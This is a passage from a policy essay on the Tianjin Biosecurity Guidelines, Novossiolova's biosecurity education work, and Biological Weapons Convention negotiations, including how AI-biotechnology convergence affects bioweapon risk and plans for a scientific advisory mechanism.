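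| Research and publication | 3. Responsible conduct of research; 5. Research process management; 7. Research findings dissemination | Know that biology can serve weapons programmes, consider biosecurity at every stage, and weigh benefit and harm when publishing |
| Learning and public trust | 6. Education and training; 8. Public engagement on science and technology | Keep the profession trained, and explain benefits and risks honestly to the public |
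| Institutions and cooperation | 9. Role of institutions; 10. International cooperation | Monitor and reduce risks, set up a training system, and share good practice across borders |

The sixth principle, on education and training, is the closest to Novossiolova's work and has three parts. First, scientists and their professional associations should maintain a fully trained scientific community that knows the relevant laws, regulations, international obligations and norms. Second, training for staff at all levels should draw on experts from several fields, including the social and human sciences, so that people understand the wider implications of biological research. Third, scientists should receive regular ethical training.

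An annual lecture would count as regular training under this principle, because the text sets no minimum hours, topics, teaching method or test. Dando and colleagues had wanted "regular, mandatory, certificated courses" to support the code, and had proposed placing education second, after ethics.

The Tianjin Guidelines call for oversight mechanisms and a culture of safety and security, but none of their ten principles directly instructs scientists to report suspected misuse. Under the academies' 2005 statement, scientists who learn of activities that violate the BWC should raise their concerns with the appropriate people or authorities. The Hague Guidelines contain a similar duty for chemists.

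### Novossiolova's part

Novossiolova contributed commentary and teaching material, but there is no evidence that she drafted the Guidelines. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* credits Peter McGrath with drafting and editing parts of the text and says that Iqbal Parker, a South African member of the partnership's biosecurity group, played an active role. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* names a team of four led by Gigi Gronvall. Neither account mentions Novossiolova, nor do Wang and colleagues. None of the three lists everyone who attended the workshops, so she may have taken part in one.

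Her commentary appeared in the first half of 2021, while others were redrafting the text. Dando and colleagues made eight suggestions for improving the 2018 proposal. The final version matches several of them. It opens with a statement of purpose, addresses individual scientists more directly and uses shorter wording. This does not prove that the paper influenced the drafters, because it recommended the Hague Guidelines as a model, and they could have consulted those without reading the paper.

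Novossiolova's 2022 notes introduce teachers to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines and quote the principles on education and public engagement in full. Her colleagues at London Metropolitan have since cited the Guidelines as a reason to expand biosecurity education. Shang describes the textbook *Essentials of Biological Security* as a resource for teaching that supports the Guidelines.

### Two hypothetical institutes

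An institute could adopt all ten principles, put them on its website and train nobody. A researcher there who is studying an animal virus unexpectedly finds that one of her changes makes a vaccine less effective. Under the fifth principle, she should consider biosecurity at all stages of research. She takes biosecurity to mean adequate containment, so she checks her containment equipment and submits the paper. The code has made no difference to her decision, as Novossiolova's theory predicts.

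Real scientists do confuse biosafety and biosecurity in this way, or at least treat biosafety as covering most of biosecurity. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a project in Switzerland with participants from more than 30 academic institutes, of which only one reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Participants stressed that their strict biosafety measures also covered much of biosecurity, and most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. The untrained institute's code still has some value, because the institute has publicly promised to train its staff and a funder or a journalist can ask why it has not.

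A second institute trains everyone well but has no channel for reporting concerns. Here the same researcher recognises the problem before she writes the paper. She tells the head of her laboratory, who needs the publication for his next grant and advises her to leave it alone. She can drop the matter, resign or contact a journalist, and most people would probably drop it. Her colleagues see what happened and learn that raising concerns is pointless. If norms grow out of daily practice, as Novossiolova argues, this institute is teaching a bad norm despite its good training.

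The second institute's problem is easier to fix. It could appoint an officer outside the researcher's line of management, set a deadline for answering concerns and promise to protect anyone who raises them in good faith. The first institute has to change what its staff notice, which takes much longer. Novossiolova and Martellini call training "an essential condition" for codes, but Novossiolova does not claim that it is enough, and her notes on the cartoons also encourage institutions to discuss a formal dual-use review. Still, an employer who reads only the Tianjin text could easily overlook the reporting channel.

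### Objections to voluntary codes

The most obvious objection to a voluntary code is that it binds no one. Like training, it will not stop a scientist determined to build a weapon, and a careless one may never read it. Supporters can reply that criminal law handles prohibition, while a code is for the much larger group of scientists who mean well. Employers can also make a code binding by writing it into contracts, and funders can make it a condition of grants. This reply is sound, but it means that much of the code's force would come from employers and funders.

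A government could also endorse the Guidelines in Geneva and spend nothing on training at home. China and Pakistan partly anticipated this problem when they proposed that members share their experience of disseminating the Guidelines and report the results to the next Review Conference. However, counting translations or workshops would not show whether any scientist had changed an experiment.

The BWC also has no body that could check whether the Tianjin Guidelines are being implemented, and no equivalent of the advisory board on education that helps the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons promote the Hague Guidelines. National academies, funders and universities could do some of the checking, but there is little sign so far that they have. Shang reports that a survey of biosecurity education projects found that elements needed to implement the Tianjin Guidelines were missing.

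### Still no endorsement by BWC members

As of early December 2026, BWC members had not endorsed the Guidelines. They came close at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, where endorsement had broad support but negotiators dropped it to try to reach consensus (CBW Events, 2022). UNIDIR's *What's Next?* lists the Guidelines among the proposals that the conference "unfortunately abandoned". CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the Guidelines had received wide support. Both descriptions are accurate, since a few objectors can block a widely supported text under a consensus rule.

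This history is some evidence against the complaint that governments could endorse the Guidelines without giving anything up. If that were true, they would have had little reason to resist. Some members may have objected to the content or to China's sponsorship, or may have wanted to trade their approval for something unrelated.

The Guidelines came up again in the working group that the 2022 conference set up. CBW Events (2026) reports that the United States proposed deleting part of the passage about them at the group's August 2026 session. The State Department had supported the project five years earlier. Even if the passage stays in the report after the group's last session in December, members will not have endorsed the Guidelines by adopting the report. Under the mandate reproduced by the BWC Working Group, the group's conclusions and recommendations go to the Tenth Review Conference,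 or to an earlier special conference if members request one, and members can decide on further action only there.

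## AI, converging technologies and scientific review under the BWC

The Tianjin Guidelines are mainly for people who work in laboratories, but biologists now do a growing share of their work on computers, often with tools that software engineers build. In UNIDIR's *Panellists Recommendations* (2026), a panellist proposes extending voluntary codes of conduct to professionals in AI and computational biology, arguing that AI engineers often lack biosecurity training. The proposal is not Novossiolova's, but it fits her view that a code does little for people who cannot recognise the danger. She has written few texts on AI, all with co-authors, and came to it through an older subject, the convergence of chemistry and biology.

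### From chemistry to AI

Convergence is the merging of previously separate fields, which gives them capabilities that none had alone. It goes further than interdisciplinary research, in which a chemist and a biologist may work on the same problem while each keeps to her own methods. Through convergence, a company can engineer yeast to make a chemical that used to come from a factory, and a chemist can synthesise a substance that used to come only from a living organism. It then becomes hard to say which science a process belongs to and which treaty covers it.

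Chapter 9 of the Handbook deals with this problem. Novossiolova replaced the usual quiz with an empty table, in which learners compare the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) under seven headings, including verification, industry involvement and the review of science. Teams then choose which of eight aspects of convergence most fundamentally challenges the two bans. One option is that new areas of research fall outside both treaties, and another is that politicians and diplomats struggle to evaluate what convergence means for disarmament.

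Novossiolova wrote the options as prompts for debate, so they are not evidence of her own opinion. The first of these two is fairly weak because both treaties cover toxins and ban substances according to their intended use, so a new substance between chemistry and biology is more likely to fall under both than under neither. The second remains more relevant because BWC members are still negotiating who should evaluate new science for them.

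In the chapter's last exercise, learners play the heads of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies who expect to profit from convergence but fear that an accident or attack would harm their business. They must draw up a joint security strategy, and Novossiolova suggests that they look at what the chemical industry did while states were negotiating the CWC. An instructor could easily give the same task to a class of AI developers.

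AI appeared briefly in Novossiolova's work in 2021, in a paper with Martellini on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They listed digitalisation, AI and the expansion of cyberspace among the forces that have changed the security landscape since the Cold War. They were concerned that different illicit activities were converging, which can make it hard to establish who carried out an attack. They also wanted the results of international forums on AI and cyber technology to inform the disarmament talks, and gave as examples the UN expert groups on state behaviour in cyberspace and on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither group deals with biology, so this was mostly a general recommendation to keep separate negotiations informed of each other.

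### Two texts from 2026

Novossiolova's main contribution under her own name is a chapter in a NATO volume on biotechnology and AI. The volume grew out of a workshop in Cartagena that the US Army Corps of Engineers and NATO's science programme chaired. Haggenmiller (2025) describes the workshop in *Convergence of AI and Biotechnology*. Novossiolova is the first of the chapter's eight authors, and its title begins "Safeguarding the Responsible Use and Equitable Benefit-Sharing of Biotechnology". In international law, "benefit-sharing" usually means that countries that supply genetic resources should receive part of what others gain from them.

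A blog post with the same title as the volume, *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), summarises the chapter in two sentences. According to the post, the chapter discusses the ethical duty to share the benefits of biotechnology fairly across the world while keeping safety standards rigorous, and explores frameworks to protect against exploitation and encourage countries to develop biological tools together. The summary does not mention AI or the BWC, or describe the frameworks, so it does not show whether Novossiolova takes a position on AI. Other contributors wrote the chapters on information hazards, the risks of spreading data or models that somebody could misuse.

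A fuller journal article from the same month, *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2026), discusses how governments should respond to deep learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in large bodies of data such as genetic sequences. Novossiolova is the thirteenth of 17 authors, so she shares the article's position, but there is no way to tell which parts she wrote.

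Deep learning speeds up the cycle in which biologists design an engineered organism, build it, test it and learn from the result. Trump and colleagues see two main difficulties: work that used to take years of experiments can now take days, and researchers may adopt a design without understanding why it works. The organism may then have properties that nobody predicted.

The article applies David Collingridge's "dilemma of control" from 1980. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to write good rules. By the time they know enough, companies and hospitals depend on it and the rules are much harder to introduce. Deep learning shortens the period in between, when governments can still deliberate.

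Trump and colleagues recommend adaptive governance, in which rule-makers revise the rules as evidence comes in. Their best example is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Companies check each order for sequences of concern and can update the check whenever scientists identify a new threat. Changing the BWC, by contrast, requires agreement among more than 180 states. Trump and colleagues also divide risk management into prevention, detection, delay and defence, and they emphasise detection and delay because these leave room to correct mistakes. The pause that influenza researchers called for during the H5N1 dispute was one such delay.

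The article is less convincing when it ranks voluntary instruments above binding ones for fast-moving risks. Trump and colleagues argue that voluntary industry standards can cover more of a sector, and sooner, than regulation, but concede that these standards lack enforcement and do not cover everyone. A DNA company that stays out of a voluntary scheme can accept orders that its members refuse, so wide coverage may still leave the most important gap open. The article's conclusion that both kinds of rule are necessary is sounder than the ranking.

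The article's proposals leave out education, the main subject of Novossiolova's work. They include codes of conduct among the voluntary instruments, but no plan for training scientists or AI developers. This weakens one of the main recommendations, that people should stay involved in automated design and risk assessment, because reviewers can catch a security problem in an AI system's design only if they have learned to look for one.

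### How much AI changes the risk

Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel describes the main worries: design tools might help people create new kinds of weapons, automated laboratories might carry out work for distant customers, and large language models might give more people the information they need to handle dangerous pathogens.

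Some recent evidence supports the view that the barriers are already falling. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, a guide for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point out that AI models outperform experts in tests of laboratory troubleshooting. They also argue that attackers gain more than defenders, because software improves faster than anyone can build the physical infrastructure needed to stop an outbreak.

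Sceptics reply that making a weapon requires hands-on skill, which people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Sceptics also stress states' motives. The Soviet Union built a biological weapons programme without AI because its leaders wanted one, while many other countries with capable biologists did not try. As CBW Events notes, biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared, and the BWC deserves much of the credit.

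*Virologist Opinions*, an interview study from 2025, supports the argument about skill. Many of the virologists were sceptical about how well AI performed in their own research, and they were even more doubtful that general-purpose models could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan. However, they were judging earlier models, and many expected to change their minds as the technology matured.

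The newer test results weaken the sceptics' case but do not settle the matter. A novice would normally ask an experienced colleague to find out why an experiment has failed, so a model that does this better than experts removes part of the barrier. But the tests measure advice, which somebody still has to carry out with real equipment and materials. Controlled trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI would be better evidence.

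When the BWC working group met in August 2026, its chair, Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He presented this as both a security challenge and an opportunity for medicine. The reports matter for any state or well-funded group that already has good laboratories, but have little bearing on novices.

Novossiolova's co-written texts place her between the two camps. Trump and colleagues call the risks real but "presently bounded by technical and data limitations", citing scarce data, the complexity of biology and the need for long experimental work. They took this assessment from a 2025 report by the US National Academies. The troubleshooting results suggest that these limits have since loosened. The group's policy argument can still hold, because they wanted governments to act before the limits eroded. Neither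 this article nor the 2021 paper weighs AI against the motives of states.

The dispute also affects how much her approach to prevention can achieve. Training and codes reach people who study biology or work in a laboratory, where colleagues may notice if something is wrong. If hands-on skill remains essential, most people capable of causing serious harm will have such a background. But if AI allows people to work without that experience, more of those capable of serious harm will never have had biosecurity training, and prevention will depend more on controls on materials and AI systems.

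### What a ban by purpose covers

Under the BWC's general purpose criterion, an agent that scientists designed with AI is as illegal as one from nature if it has no peaceful justification. The position is less clear for the AI system itself, which is neither an agent nor a toxin. Four hypothetical cases show the difference:

| Case | Position under the BWC | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to design an agent for a weapon | Prohibited, since the ban includes development | A reliable way for others to find out |
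| A laboratory uses AI to design a vaccine | Permitted, since the purpose is peaceful | Someone who notices if the results create a new risk |
| A terrorist group uses a public AI model to seek a weapon | The state where the group operates must prevent it | Effective national laws and policing |
| A company releases a model that strangers could misuse | Unclear | An agreement on what states should require of the company |

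Trump and colleagues describe deep learning in biotechnology as lying outside the risks that existing frameworks were designed to handle. This is only partly true of the BWC. Its ban covers new methods without amendment, so slow treaty change matters less than they imply. It matters much more for the measures that support the ban, such as verification, guidance to governments and the scientific advice that members need to apply an old rule to new tools.

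AI also makes the criterion harder to apply. A large stock of a pathogen can reveal a laboratory's hostile purpose, but a design on a computer requires no physical stock, and a weapons developer and a vaccine researcher may use the same software early in their work. Anyone judging the purpose would have to rely more on records, funding and the people involved.

### How members review new science

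BWC members have traditionally examined scientific developments at their Review Conferences, which take place about every five years. In 2011 they added science to the agenda of their annual meetings, and from 2018 to 2020 it was one of five themes for meetings of experts. They also receive informal advice. In February 2026, for example, UNIDIR and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit organised an online briefing on advanced AI, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). But members have no permanent scientific body, whereas the organisation that implements the CWC has a Scientific Advisory Board.

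AI changes a lot in the five years between BWC Review Conferences. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the first week of the last one, in November 2022, and the next will not take place until 2027.

In Chapter 11 of the Handbook, learners try the work of a scientific advisory body. Each team acts as an expert group that must choose one development, identify its benefits and risks for the BWC, and make at least two recommendations to member states. Novossiolova tells the teams to consider how much science their readers know. She also asks whether any measure would damage research so much that they would want to avoid it in all circumstances.

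Suppose a team picks AI software that designs proteins. The benefits might include faster work on vaccines, and the risks might include designs that existing safety checks miss. The team could recommend that states share their experience of overseeing such software and that experts review the subject again after a year. It might reject a ban on publishing all new methods because this would also hold back researchers who develop defences. To defend these choices, a biologist has to explain the science to a diplomat, which is a large part of what a real advisory body would do.

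The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes an exercise held in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. Experts from all five UN regional groups simulated a meeting of an advisory mechanism and discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and international cooperation.

The participants first had to establish what they meant by AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's meeting report notes that AI has no official definition and treats it as a collective term for several fields, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics. For the BWC, it singles out biological design software and language models that can analyse large amounts of biological data. The distinction matters because a recommendation about design software might make no sense for a chatbot. The exercise was a reasonable test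 of how experts from different regions might discuss a difficult subject, but it could not show whether governments would agree on the membership or authority of a real body.

### The proposed mechanism and the talks

Governments have been negotiating those questions since the 2022 Review Conference, which asked the working group to recommend how to set up a mechanism for reviewing science. CBW Events describes the design as it stood in August 2026. A Review Group would report to member states every year, and each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. There would also be a Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects. Experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

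The annual reports were a compromise. Some delegations had wanted reports every year, while others wanted only the Review Conference, held every five years, to consider them. The annual schedule is better for AI, although members would still have to act on the reports.

Delegates also discussed what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest. Some worried that declarations would have little force without a penalty, and others asked whether the country that nominated the expert should share the blame. Conflicts of interest are particularly relevant to AI because many of the people who know the most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them.

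By the end of the August session, members had provisionally agreed on the Review Group's topics, the reporting schedule and how to replace Reporting Committee members who leave. Meyer had set aside the question of what role consensus should play in the new arrangements because views were too far apart. If the mechanism's experts needed unanimity, one of them could block an uncomfortable finding about AI, but some governments may refuse to accept a body that can reach conclusions over their objections.

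The literature review *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* lists a scientific advisory mechanism among the measures researchers have proposed against biological weapons. It also lists training and specialised teaching materials, which are closer to Novossiolova's own work. The advisory mechanism and the training would support each other, since expert advice is more useful to officials and scientists who already understand the basic problem. The experts should not focus only on AI. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture.

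A trade dispute could delay the science mechanism or even cause it to fail, because members are negotiating it together with a second mechanism, for international cooperation. In August they rearranged paragraphs so that the two texts would mirror each other. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell it to them, while exporters want to keep control of those decisions.

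CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. One possibility is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no provision on peaceful cooperation and so would not require a balance between two mechanisms. However, the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so scientific advice under it would mainly help to investigate alleged attacks, whereas the more important question about AI is how to prevent them.

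Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement in December but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding". Meyer told members that they might have to find a way for the 2027 Review Conference to put some decisions into effect at once, or they could be waiting until the following conference in 2032.

The working group opened its last session in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He noted that the BWC has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. The draft report would lead to the scientific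 body and the cooperation mechanism if members adopt it and the Review Conference acts on it, but it leaves verification to another working group.
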